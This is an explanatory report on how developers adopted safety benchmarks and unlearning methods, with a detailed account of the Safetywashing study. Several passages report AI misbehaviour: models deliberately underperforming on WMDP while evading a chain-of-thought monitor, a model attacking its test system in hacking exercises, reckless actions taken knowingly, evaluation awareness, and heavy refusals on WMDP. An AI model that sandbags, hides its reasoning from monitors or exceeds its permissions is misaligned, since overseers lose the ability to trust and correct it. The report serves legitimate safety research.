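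Li and colleagues tested that assumption in biology with 122 questions they had removed during screening as too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about as accurately on these private questions as on the public biology questions, both before and after the researchers removed hazardous knowledge from the models. This supports using WMDP as a proxy in biology, though the researchers tested only two models and did not repeat the check for chemistry or cybersecurity.

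A low WMDP score should mean that a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but it can also mean that the model refused to answer. When Desai and colleagues gave 1,000 WMDP questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it refused 666 of them, and they marked each refusal as wrong. Even with every other answer correct, it would have scored 33.4%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A high score does not show that a model is dangerous either, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, because the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

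Few developers other than xAI publish WMDP scores, but OpenAI used WMDP questions to test whether GPT-6 Astra could deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging, without a monitor detecting it. The monitor was another AI system that read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI told Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to underperform on 400 WMDP questions, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, the monitor caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's.

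This is a safety use, but not the one WMDP was designed for. WMDP was meant to measure hazardous knowledge and give researchers a target when trying to remove it. OpenAI needed questions that its models could normally answer, so that it could detect when they were deliberately underperforming. It ran the same experiment with an internal set of programming tasks.

### RMU

Li and colleagues introduced RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) in the same paper as WMDP. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses certain knowledge. Developers usually train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the knowledge remains available to an attacker who gets around the refusal. If unlearning works, that attacker finds little of use.

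RMU works on a model's activations, the lists of numbers that represent each token (a word or part of a word) as it passes through the model's layers. It starts with two copies of a model. One stays frozen, and training changes the other so as to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. The loss has two parts:

- forget loss = the average of ‖M_updated(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens t in hazardous texts
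- retain loss = the average of ‖M_updated(t) − M_frozen(t)‖² over the tokens t in harmless texts
- total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

M_updated(t) and M_frozen(t) are the activations of the two copies at one chosen layer, and ‖…‖² is the squared distance between two lists of numbers. The vector u has length 1 and a random direction that stays fixed throughout training. The number c sets how far along that direction the target lies, and α sets the weight of the retain loss.

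The forget loss is small when hazardous text always produces activations close to the same arbitrary point, c·u. Li and colleagues found that later layers process activations poorly when an earlier layer has made them very large, so the model can no longer use its knowledge of the text. The retain loss is small when harmless text produces the same activations as before. Training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it, which saves memory.

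The hazardous texts were biology papers and passages from the code-sharing site GitHub. For the harmless texts, Li and colleagues first collected ordinary material on biology and computing, but RMU worked better with general Wikipedia text. Training on the biology and computing material seems to have taught the model some of what RMU was meant to remove. The researchers did not try to remove chemical knowledge, because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

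The researchers tested RMU on three openly available models and compared it with three older unlearning methods on the smallest, Zephyr-7B. All figures are percentages of correct answers, and random guessing would score 25%.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 |
| Zephyr-7B with LLMU | 59.5 | 39.5 | 44.7 |
| Zephyr-7B with SCRUB | 43.8 | 39.3 | 51.2 |
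| Zephyr-7B with SSD | 50.2 | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Zephyr-7B with RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 |
| Yi-34B, original | 75.3 | 49.7 | 72.6 |
| Yi-34B with RMU | 30.7 | 29.0 | 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, original | 74.8 | 52.0 | 68.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B with RMU | 34.0 | 30.8 | 67.1 |

RMU removed about 84% of Zephyr-7B's above-chance accuracy on the biology questions and lowered its MMLU score by one percentage point. The older methods removed less and lowered the MMLU score far more. But MMLU averages over 57 subjects, so the score can stay high despite large losses in a few of them. Zephyr-7B kept its knowledge of general biology and computer science but lost introductory virology and computer security, which students and defenders also need.

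There is less evidence that RMU actually removed the knowledge. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recover the answers from the model's activations, and these did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated attack on Yi-34B, using one biology question and one cybersecurity question. The attack overcame the original model's refusals in under 50 steps but produced only gibberish from the altered model after 2,500. The biology papers in the training material were the same ones the question writers had used, so WMDP is a fairly easy test of whether RMU can remove a whole field of hazardous knowledge.

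There is no sign that a leading developer has used RMU in a released model, and there is some evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic have not. GPT-6 Astra scored 84.8% on WMDP, far above the roughly 30% that the models above scored after RMU. Anthropic uses the same weights (the numbers set in training, which RMU would change) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, so unlearning cannot explain the difference between them. Mythos 5's score on VCT also shows that those weights still hold a great deal of virology knowledge.

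Anthropic's release does resemble another proposal in the WMDP paper. Li and colleagues suggested that developers offer an unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users such as security professionals and virologists. Anthropic offers Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners. It separates the two with classifiers that detect requests about subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model answers those requests instead of Fable 5. Unlike unlearning, this approach restricts access to the knowledge without removing it from the model.

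### Representation engineering and circuit breakers

Li and colleagues based RMU on representation engineering, a set of techniques for reading and steering a model's activations that Andy Zou, Hendrycks and others introduced in 2023. To read a concept such as honesty, researchers give the model many pairs of prompts that differ mainly in that concept, such as one telling it to be honest and one telling it to be dishonest. They record the activations for each prompt and find the direction, v, along which the pairs differ most consistently. If h is the model's activations on new text, the dot product h·v indicates how strongly the concept is present. To steer the model, they replace h with h + kv, where k is positive to strengthen the concept or negative to weaken it.

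Circuit breakers (2024) apply this idea to refusals. Like RMU, the method trains a copy of a model with one loss for harmful text and another for harmless text. The harmless-text loss again keeps activations as they were. The harmful-text loss pushes the new activations toward right angles with the old ones, where the cosine of the angle between them is 0. A model that starts to produce something harmful should then become incoherent partway through, even if an attacker has got past its initial refusal.

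Anthropic now reads and steers activations as a routine part of safety testing. Its system card has sections on monitoring activations automatically, on signs that a model is aware it is being tested, and on suppressing the internal representations of this awareness. Suppression matters because a model may behave better when it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic also concludes from activations that Mythos 5 is aware that some of its reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them. OpenAI relies mainly on the chain of thought to oversee its models, but mentions activation monitoring as another possible method.

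These practices closely match the aims of representation engineering, but it is not clear that Anthropic borrowed them from that work. Other groups developed similar techniques at about the same time, and Li and colleagues cite two of them alongside Zou's paper. Anthropic also has its own large research programme on the inner workings of models. The evidence suggests that Anthropic adopted the general approach, but it is uncertain how much of the credit belongs to Zou and Hendrycks.

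There is even less evidence that developers adopted circuit breakers. The safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI describe work differently. Anthropic relies on classifiers outside the model, while OpenAI combines classifiers with adversarial training, which teaches the model to resist attacks found by an automated attacker called GPT-Red.

### HarmBench

HarmBench (2024) tests whether a model still refuses harmful requests when someone tries to trick it into complying. It combines a fixed list of requests with a range of automated attacks that rewrite them. A classifier then judges whether the model's response does what was requested. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that worked, so a lower rate is better. Earlier researchers had used different requests and different rules for judging success, which made attacks and defences hard to compare. HarmBench was intended as a common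 standard.

Researchers use HarmBench, though developers rarely report results on it. Desai and colleagues ran it on 53 models, using the classifier the Center for AI Safety released with it.

Like HarmBench, OpenAI's own tests for GPT-6 Astra measure refusal under automated attack. The first used a fixed set of prompts that attacking models had written to get past earlier GPT models' refusals. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that wasn't used in Astra's training, so they tested whether Astra could resist unfamiliar attacks. The second used attackers that read each response and changed their approach over several turns. But OpenAI used its own prompts, so the results don't provide the common standard that HarmBench was meant to create.

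Some members of the group have had more influence through a company. Zou co-founded Gray Swan, which sells tests of how well AI systems resist attack, and both Anthropic and OpenAI use its prompt injection tests. OpenAI ran 1,810 Gray Swan attacks and reported an estimated 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 achieved the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark.

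### ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI

ETHICS (2020), the group's test of moral judgement, contains more than 130,000 short examples covering justice, duties, virtues, utilitarianism and everyday morality. In the justice part, for instance, the model judges whether a reason for treating someone differently is acceptable, while in the utilitarianism part it judges which of two situations is more pleasant.

None of the releases that Desai and colleagues list includes an ETHICS score. Developers mainly report results on the dataset indirectly, through MMLU. About 6% of that test is a "Moral Scenarios" category that uses material from ETHICS, so an MMLU score includes results on that material but doesn't show them separately.

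Developers now judge their models' values mostly against their own documents. Anthropic measures how closely Mythos 5 follows Claude's constitution, which describes the character and conduct the company wants from the model. OpenAI trains its models to apply its Model Spec, which serves a similar purpose. Tests based on such documents can cover situations that ETHICS does not, but each company sets its own standard.

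MACHIAVELLI (2023) tests how AI agents act rather than how they judge actions. Alexander Pan, Hendrycks and colleagues collected 134 text adventure games in which the player reads a scene, chooses what to do next, and earns points for reaching the game's goals. A language model labelled the scenes for harm to others, gains in power, and ethical violations such as deception, so the researchers could measure both how well an agent plays and how badly it behaves. They found some tension between earning points and behaving well, which they could reduce by instructing or training agents to act more ethically.

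Neither Stanford HAI nor Desai and colleagues counted MACHIAVELLI. Desai and colleagues left out every test that takes more than one turn, so their data cannot show whether developers use MACHIAVELLI. Anthropic's table of contents does not list it, and the system cards and surveys described here contain no MACHIAVELLI score for any other leading model of 2025 or 2026.

Developers also study whether agents break rules when that helps them succeed, but in settings closer to their customers' work. OpenAI gave its models extremely difficult hacking exercises and planted an easier route to a solution in the surrounding test system, which the models had no permission to attack. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI developed the exercises after an incident involving its own models and the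 AI company Hugging Face, so MACHIAVELLI was probably not the direct inspiration.

### GPQA, TruthfulQA and BBQ

Safety-minded academics outside Hendrycks's group built three datasets that developers adopted more widely. Their histories show how differently uptake can turn out.

David Rein and colleagues at New York University built GPQA in 2023 for experiments on scalable oversight, in which a person supervises a model that knows more than they do. These experiments need questions that experts can answer, so that researchers can tell whether the supervision worked, but that the supervisor cannot answer alone. Rein and colleagues therefore had specialists write difficult questions, then gave the questions to skilled people from other fields, who had unlimited time and web access. Experts in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, while people from other fields answered 34% correctly. A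 researcher could then give a non-expert a model's help, for example by having two models argue for different answers, and see whether the person's accuracy rose.

GPQA's questions are hard to look up and have reliable answers, so they also make a good test of what a model knows, and developers adopted GPQA mainly for that purpose. Anthropic, for example, reports results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of the most reliable questions, in the capabilities chapter of its system card.

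GPQA still has some connection with oversight. OpenAI uses its questions, along with those of MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, to test how far a model can control its own chain of thought. The model must answer a question while following an arbitrary rule, such as reasoning only in lowercase letters, and the test measures whether it follows the rule, not whether its answer is correct. A model that can do this easily might also be able to hide its reasoning from a monitor. For chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-6 Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

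Developers reported results on TruthfulQA (2021) for a shorter time. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans wrote 817 questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. A model that imitates human writing can repeat these errors, and at the time larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones. In 2023, OpenAI reported a TruthfulQA score for GPT-4 and Meta reported one for Llama 2. But Desai and colleagues list no TruthfulQA score for any of the 11 more recent models they cover. Anthropic's June 2026 card has headings for factual errors, false premises and MASK, a newer honesty test, but none for TruthfulQA.

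Of the three, developers still report only BBQ (2021), the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, as a safety benchmark. Alicia Parrish and colleagues, also at New York University, wrote its questions about nine kinds of social bias. In an example from Desai and colleagues, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must answer which of them is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell, because the text doesn't include that information. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype. Other versions include the missing fact, to test whether a model will give the correct answer when it contradicts a stereotype.

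Desai and colleagues point out that a model could also answer "John" because it reasons poorly, which makes an accuracy score hard to interpret. BBQ has a separate bias score, but developers report it less often. Anthropic was still reporting BBQ results in June 2026, in a section on bias that also covers political even-handedness and elections.

Personal connections may have helped adoption. Samuel Bowman, who co-wrote GPQA and BBQ, went on to work at Anthropic, which reports results on both. But OpenAI and others adopted GPQA without that link, so it cannot be the main reason GPQA succeeded.

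### Uptake by tool

The table separates the three forms of uptake. "None found" means the system cards and surveys discussed above contain no evidence that a leading developer used the tool in 2025 or 2026. It does not rule out unpublished use.

| Tool | Purpose | Form of uptake | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Measure practical knowledge of laboratory work with viruses | Published scores; internal use in decisions about safeguards | Anthropic and OpenAI system cards, 2026 |
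| WMDP | Measure hazardous knowledge | Published scores, mainly from xAI; internal use in a test of sandbagging | Desai and colleagues; OpenAI |
| RMU | Remove hazardous knowledge | None found | GPT-6 Astra scores 84.8% on WMDP; Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights |
| Representation engineering | Read and steer activations | Possibly a borrowed method | Anthropic uses similar techniques, which several groups developed |
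| Circuit breakers | Interrupt harmful output from within the model | None found | Anthropic and OpenAI describe other safeguards |
| HarmBench | Measure refusal under attack | None found | No score in Desai and colleagues' appendix; OpenAI reports its own attack tests |
| ETHICS | Test moral judgements | Published only as part of MMLU | About 6% of MMLU's questions derive from it |
| MACHIAVELLI | Measure harmful and power-seeking choices in games | None found | No heading in Anthropic's card; the surveys did not cover it |
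| GPQA | Support experiments on supervising more knowledgeable models | Published scores, as a capability benchmark; internal use in a test of monitoring | Stanford HAI; Anthropic; OpenAI |
| TruthfulQA | Test whether models repeat common misconceptions | Published scores in 2023; none found for recent models | GPT-4 and Llama 2 reports; Desai and colleagues |
| BBQ | Measure social bias | Published scores, as a safety benchmark | Three of 11 models in Desai and colleagues' appendix; Anthropic, June 2026 |

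## What did the 2024 safetywashing study measure and find?

TruthfulQA and GPQA both came out of safety research, and developers published scores on both. A higher score on such a test isn't progress in safety if the model does better only because it is larger and knows more, since its developer would have made the same gain without any safety work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how often safety benchmarks have this problem. It tested dozens of language models and found that about half of the safety benchmarks it examined ranked the models in much the same order as general capability did.

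The researchers use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. A developer that trains a larger model, sees its TruthfulQA score rise and advertises the model as more honest is safetywashing, perhaps without meaning to. The researchers contrast this with differential safety progress, which is improvement in safety beyond what comes with greater general capability.

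Hendrycks had the idea for the study and made the main decisions about its framing, and Mazeika and Pan were among the co-authors. The study covered some of their own benchmarks, including ETHICS, MACHIAVELLI, HarmBench and WMDP, as well as other people's.

### The capabilities score

The study covers 27 base models, which have only learned to continue text, and 26 chat models, which have been trained further to follow instructions and, usually, to refuse some requests. All are open-weight models from 2024 or earlier, and the chat models range in size from Qwen-1.5 0.5B, with half a billion parameters, to Falcon 180B. Ren and colleagues left closed models out of the main analysis, partly because outsiders cannot easily obtain the probabilities these models assign to possible answers.

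The researchers first collected each model's results on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU, MATH, GSM8K (arithmetic word problems), MedQA (medical examination questions), and several tests of everyday reasoning. The results form a matrix with one row per model and one column per benchmark.

Raw scores in different columns are not comparable, since 40% is a poor result on an easy multiple-choice test and was a very good one on MATH in 2021. Ren and colleagues therefore standardised each column and combined the 12 results into one number:

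- standardised result: z_ij = (x_ij − mean_j) / s_j
- capabilities score of model i = v_1·z_i1 + v_2·z_i2 + … + v_12·z_i12

Here x_ij is the raw score of model i on benchmark j, and mean_j and s_j are the mean and standard deviation of the scores on that benchmark across all the models. The weights v_1 to v_12 come from principal component analysis, which treats each model as a point in a 12-dimensional space, with one dimension per benchmark. The first principal component is the direction in which the points are most spread out. If models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest, the points form a long, thin cloud, and a model's position along its length captures most of the difference between that model and the others.

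To find the weights, the researchers calculated a 12 × 12 matrix, C, of the rank correlations between benchmarks. Ranks are less sensitive than raw scores to a few unusual models. The weights are the entries of the unit vector v that satisfies Cv = λv for the largest possible λ, and the component explains λ/12 of the variance. This share was 70.8% for chat models and 78.3% for base models.

The resulting score is close to a plain average of the standardised benchmark results. Among chat models, the 12 capability benchmarks have an average pairwise correlation of 0.675. Equal weights would therefore explain (1 + 11 × 0.675)/12, or 70.2%, of the variance, only slightly less than the best possible weights explain. Using a simple average instead of principal component analysis would change little in the study.

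### The capabilities correlation

The second step compares the capabilities score with each safety benchmark. Ren and colleagues first reversed some scores so that higher always meant safer. A jailbreak test, for instance, counts the attacks that failed, and on WMDP a model with more hazardous knowledge gets a lower score. They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the two sets of scores. When no two models tie, the formula is:

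ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models, and d is the difference between a model's rank on capability and its rank on the safety benchmark. The result is 1 (or 100%) if the two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

The next table shows an example with five of the chat models. The capabilities scores are real, but both safety benchmarks and their scores are invented.

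| Model | Capabilities score | Rank | Invented benchmark A | Rank | d² | Invented benchmark B | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 4.58 | 1 | 78 | 1 | 0 | 60 | 4 | 9 |
| Llama-3 8B | 1.10 | 2 | 70 | 3 | 1 | 52 | 5 | 9 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.72 | 3 | 74 | 2 | 1 | 71 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama-2 7B | −1.86 | 4 | 55 | 4 | 0 | 75 | 1 | 9 |
| Qwen-1.5 0.5B | −7.56 | 5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 66 | 3 | 4 |

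With five models, n(n² − 1) is 120. On benchmark A, the squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.90, a capabilities correlation of 90%. A developer could expect a better score on A just from building a more capable model. On benchmark B, the squared differences add up to 32, so ρ = 1 − 192/120 = −0.60. More capable models tend to do worse on B, so a developer would need to do something other than increase capability to raise its score.

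Rank correlation doesn't measure how large the differences between scores are. If every model scored between 70% and 71% on a benchmark, the correlation could still be 100%, but the gain would be too small to advertise. Ren and colleagues therefore also considered the slope, or how much the safety score rises as the capabilities score rises. In their view, a benchmark is most open to safetywashing when both the correlation and the slope are high.

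### The check against training compute

Because a capabilities score depends on which benchmarks go into it, Ren and colleagues also correlated each safety benchmark with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Where no published figure existed, they estimated it as 6 × parameters × training tokens. For example, a model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens would need about 8.4 × 10²² operations. They had compute figures for 21 of the 26 chat models.

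Compute and the capabilities score had a rank correlation of 96.5% among base models. This supports the view that the capabilities score measures something general, since the amount of compute doesn't depend on how the test questions were written. Because the two measures are so closely correlated, the compute correlations serve more as a check on the main results than as separate evidence.

### What counts as a high correlation

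Ren and colleagues treat a correlation below 40% as low. As examples of high correlations, they give the capability benchmarks' average correlation with one another, which is 67.5%, and the 81.5% correlation between the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American university entrance tests that measure much the same thing.

The 40% threshold is a convention, but a reasonable one for a sample of this size. If two rankings of 26 independent models were unrelated, their correlation would be above about 39% or below about -39% only one time in 20.

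The 67.5% figure is a fairly lenient standard because it compares single benchmarks with each other, while a capabilities correlation compares a benchmark with a summary of 12. A fairer standard is how closely each of those 12 capability benchmarks correlates with the summary score. Among chat models, the average is 83%, with MMLU at 83.2% and MATH the lowest at 61.5%. These figures are slightly inflated because each benchmark is part of the score, but they show roughly how an ordinary capability benchmark scores by this method.

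### Results by area

All the figures below are for chat models. A dash means that Ren and colleagues gave no figure.

| Area | Benchmark | What it tests | Capabilities correlation (%) | Compute correlation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | MT-Bench | Answers in 80 conversations, with a language model as judge | 78.7 | 79.8 |
| Human preferences | Chatbot Arena | Which of two anonymous models people prefer | 62.1 | 61.5 |
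| Ethics | ETHICS | Moral judgements | 82.2 | 81.6 |
| Ethics | MACHIAVELLI | Harmful behaviour in text games | −49.9 | −31.6 |
| Ethics | Sycophancy test | Repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8 | −66.8 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, multiple-choice | Common misconceptions | 81.2 | 83.1 |
| Scalable oversight | GPQA | Graduate-level science | 77.7 | 77.2 |
| Scalable oversight | QuALITY | Understanding of long passages | 88.8 | 91.6 |
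| Bias | BBQ, ambiguous | Stereotypes, when the text does not give the answer | −37.3 | −17.5 |
| Bias | BBQ, disambiguated | The same, when the text gives the answer | 76.8 | – |
| Bias | CrowS-Pairs | Preference for stereotyped sentences | 28.5 | 2.8 |
| Bias | Discrim-Eval | Unequal treatment in decisions such as loans | 33.2 | 34.2 |
| Fixed adversarial text | ANLI | Inference questions that fooled older models | 81.5 | 86.1 |
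| Fixed adversarial text | AdvGLUE | Language tasks with typos and other distortions | 65.5 | 69.2 |
| Fixed adversarial text | AdvGLUE++ | Language tasks with stronger distortions | 45.8 | 48.5 |
| Jailbreaks | Human-written | Refusal despite prompts that people devised | −31.4 | −15.2 |
| Jailbreaks | TAP | Refusal despite prompts that a language model refined | −42.8 | −22.5 |
| Jailbreaks | GCG | Refusal despite suffixes from an automated search | −28.4 | −9.2 |
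| Hazardous knowledge | WMDP, three subjects | Lack of knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | −81.1 to −87.5 | −83.0 to −91.1 |

Ten of the 19 rows have a capabilities correlation above 40%, which matches the researchers' summary of "around half". The exact share means little because it depends on which benchmarks they chose and how one counts the parts of each. The differences within each area are more informative.

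#### Ethics

ETHICS, the group's own test of moral judgement, follows the capabilities score about as closely as MMLU does and more closely than MATH does, so it behaves like a capability benchmark. MMLU, one of the 12 inputs to that score, includes questions from ETHICS, but this overlap can't be the main reason. In the version of the study published in the proceedings of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, Ren and colleagues also calculated separate scores for mathematics, knowledge and common sense. ETHICS had a correlation of 85.0% with the common-sense score, which includes neither MMLU nor MATH.

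Ren and colleagues suggest a distinction between moral knowledge and behaviour. ETHICS tests whether a model recognises what people consider wrong, and models trained on more text that reason better usually recognise it more often. The sycophancy test measures behaviour, and the more capable chat models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. The researchers warn against relying on this distinction without measurement. Even within ETHICS, the correlations with capability vary widely, from 38.8% for questions about duties to 75.0% for questions about utilitarianism.

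The MACHIAVELLI result is less certain because its direction differs between the study's two versions. The table follows the longer version, in which more capable models behave worse, with correlations of −46% to −53% for three measures of harm, power-seeking and ethical violations. In the conference version, which covers 22 chat models, the same measures have correlations of 46% to 55%, and the researchers conclude that power-seeking declines as models improve. The correlations are so similar in size that one version probably has the sign reversed. The correlation for Ambiguous BBQ also changes sign, from −37.3% to 29%, but it is low in both versions.

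#### Human preferences, truthfulness and oversight

People tend to prefer answers from more capable models, so tests of how well a model satisfies people, such as MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, largely measure capability. Ren and colleagues conclude that "alignment", when researchers measure it by human preference, is hard to tell apart from capability.

GPQA and QuALITY are also capability benchmarks by this standard. Developers already report GPQA as one, and the conference version of the study includes it among the capability benchmarks that make up the score. Ren and colleagues also criticise scalable oversight as a field, arguing that its methods often amount to better question-answering. The correlation is weaker evidence for that criticism. It shows that accuracy on GPQA tracks capability, but an oversight experiment measures how much a supervisor's accuracy improves with help, which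 the study did not test.

For TruthfulQA, the correlation depends on how answers are scored. It is 81.2% in the multiple-choice form. It falls to 32.8% when models write their own answers and another model judges only whether those answers are true, but a model can do well on that measure by saying "I have no comment" every time. When answers must also be informative, the correlation rises to 72.9%. Better models therefore seem to score higher on TruthfulQA in large part because they know the answers, rather than because they avoid saying false things.

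#### Bias

BBQ shows the sharpest contrast within a single dataset. More capable chat models did no better on its ambiguous questions, but scores on the disambiguated ones, which are closer to a reading exercise, had a 76.8% correlation with capability. BBQ includes the disambiguated questions as a comparison for the ambiguous ones. Google DeepMind nevertheless reported the disambiguated score as a safety result for Gemma, its family of open-weight models, which Ren and colleagues give as an example of how developers disregard a benchmark's intended use. In later tests on 53 models, Desai and colleagues similarly found that BBQ accuracy ranks models more like reasoning benchmarks than like other tests of bias.

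#### Robustness and jailbreaks

Ren and colleagues found that whether more capable models are harder to trick depends on the kind of trick. Before the study, one could argue that a very intelligent system should not fall for simple tricks, or that it still might, since intelligent people see optical illusions.

More capable models do better on fixed sets of misleading text. AdvGLUE consists of ordinary language tasks that researchers distorted to confuse older models. Scores on the undistorted tasks have a 61.7% correlation with general capabilities, and scores on the distorted ones have a 65.5% correlation, so the distortions did not separate robustness from capability.

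The pattern is even stronger in image classifiers. Ren and colleagues measured their capability by accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark. This had a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered but misleading photographs that Hendrycks and others, including Steven Basart, built to test robustness. The photographs exposed a distinctive weakness in one generation of classifiers, but for later ones they seem to be no different from other hard photographs. By contrast, more accurate classifiers were no better at withstanding small pixel changes that an attacker calculates to cause a mistake (a correlation of −41.8%).

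As with the pixel attacks, more capable chat models did not resist jailbreaks better. The correlation between capability and jailbreak resistance ranged from −28.4% to −42.8% for chat models and from −61.5% to −79.2% for base models, so chat training weakened the negative correlation but did not reverse it. Base models aren't trained to refuse, so a more capable one probably produces the harmful text more competently.

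#### Hazardous knowledge

WMDP scores correlate with capability more strongly than most benchmarks in the study, but the correlation is negative. A model that knows more biology also knows more of the biology that could help an attacker. In the study's conference version, WMDP's biology score has a correlation of −95.0% with the knowledge score, which combines MMLU, MedQA and a test of school science.

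WMDP is nonetheless hard to use for safetywashing, because a developer that only makes its model more capable will get a worse safety score. To improve the score, the developer has to remove or withhold hazardous knowledge. A strong correlation is therefore a sign of possible safetywashing only when it is positive. The WMDP result also shows why Ren and colleagues reject the idea that AI becomes safer overall as it becomes more capable, since progress that improves truthfulness scores also increases the potential for misuse.

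### Calibration as a worked case

For most of these benchmarks, the study shows a correlation but doesn't establish why it exists. Calibration is an exception, because the formula for one common measure explains the result. Researchers have two main measures of calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Humanity's Last Exam reports one of them, RMS (root mean square) calibration error. The other, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong answer as 0. Lower is better for both.

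To see what the Brier score contains, take all the answers that a model gives with confidence c, and let a be the share of them that are right. A right answer contributes (1 − c)² to the score and a wrong one contributes c². The average for this group is:

- a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c²
- = c² − 2ac + a
- = (c − a)² + a(1 − a)

The last step adds and subtracts a². Averaging over all levels of confidence gives:

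Brier score = average of (c − a)² + average of a(1 − a)

The first part is the calibration term, and its square root is the RMS calibration error. The second is the refinement term, which contains only accuracy, not confidence. According to the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021), Sanders split the Brier score this way in 1963, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) has the same algebra line by line.

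Using the Brier score to compare two models' calibration can favor the one that is worse calibrated. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A second model is right 95% of the time but always states 80% confidence. It is 15 points underconfident, yet it gets a better (lower) Brier score of 0.15² + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.07.

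In this simple form, the refinement term is largest at 50% accuracy, so below that point it would rise as a model improved. Ren and colleagues' version avoids this because it covers the probabilities of all the answer options, not just the chosen one. The refinement term is then the sum of q(1 − q) over the options, as in *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025), where q is how often each option is actually correct. This sum shrinks as a model gets better at singling out the right answer. Leaving aside a constant factor, it is 0.75 for four equally likely options, 0.48 if one option has a 70% chance and the others 10% each, and 0 if one option is certain.

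The measurements were consistent with the algebra. For calibration, Ren and colleagues compared each measure with accuracy on the same questions rather than with the capabilities score. They again reversed the scores so that higher meant better.

| Measure | Chat models on MMLU: correlation with accuracy (%) | Image classifiers on ImageNet: correlation with accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 95.5 | 98.5 |
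| RMS calibration error | 20.1 | 15.2 |

The refinement term usefully penalises predictions that are calibrated but do not distinguish between cases, as *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) explains. For example, if it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated but gives no indication of which days are more likely to be rainy. The Brier score also works well for comparing calibration methods on a single model if the model's accuracy stays the same, but it becomes misleading when researchers use it to compare the calibration of different models.

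RMS calibration error is not fully independent of accuracy either, as the scores on Humanity's Last Exam illustrate. The low correlation on MMLU was found in these particular models, and the correlation changes with the questions. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, it was 47.9%, above the researchers' 40% threshold. It fell to −7.0% after temperature tuning, a simple adjustment that makes a model more or less confident on every question.

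The choice of measure also matters for newer safety benchmarks. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied a test in which models judge whether records of AI agents' actions are unsafe. The correlation between scores on this test and MMLU scores was 0.71 when the test score covered both safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 when it covered safe records alone.

### Where safetywashing comes from

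Ren and colleagues name three sources of safetywashing:

- **Safety by association.** People tend to regard work as safety research because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher produced it, even if the same paper under other names would pass for ordinary capabilities research.
- **Public relations.** Companies report safety scores that rise with capability in order to look responsible, especially when they face public pressure or regulation.
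- **Grant applications.** Researchers describe work that mainly advances capabilities as safety work because that appeals to funders.

These are plausible, but the study has no data on how common each one is. Its measurements show which benchmarks would allow safetywashing, but apart from the Gemma example, they provide little evidence of who has done it.

One possible remedy is a rule about how benchmarks are used, such as comparing safety methods only on the same model. Ren and colleagues doubt that such rules last. They point to Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich's 2019 test of how well image classifiers work on pictures with blur, noise or other damage. Its scoring accounted for a classifier's general accuracy, but later researchers moved to measures that did not. Once a benchmark is popular, there is strong pressure to raise the score by whatever means work. Ren and colleagues therefore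 prefer benchmarks that exclude capability by design, as RMS calibration error does by leaving out the refinement term.

### What the researchers recommend

The longer version of the study recommends that people who create a safety benchmark report its capabilities correlation. They should look for safety properties that do not improve with capability and build benchmarks around those. Developers should not claim to have made a model safer unless they have made differential progress. They should not present scores on benchmarks that correlate highly with capabilities as evidence of safety. The researchers also want developers to repeat the measurements regularly, because new training methods can change a correlation.

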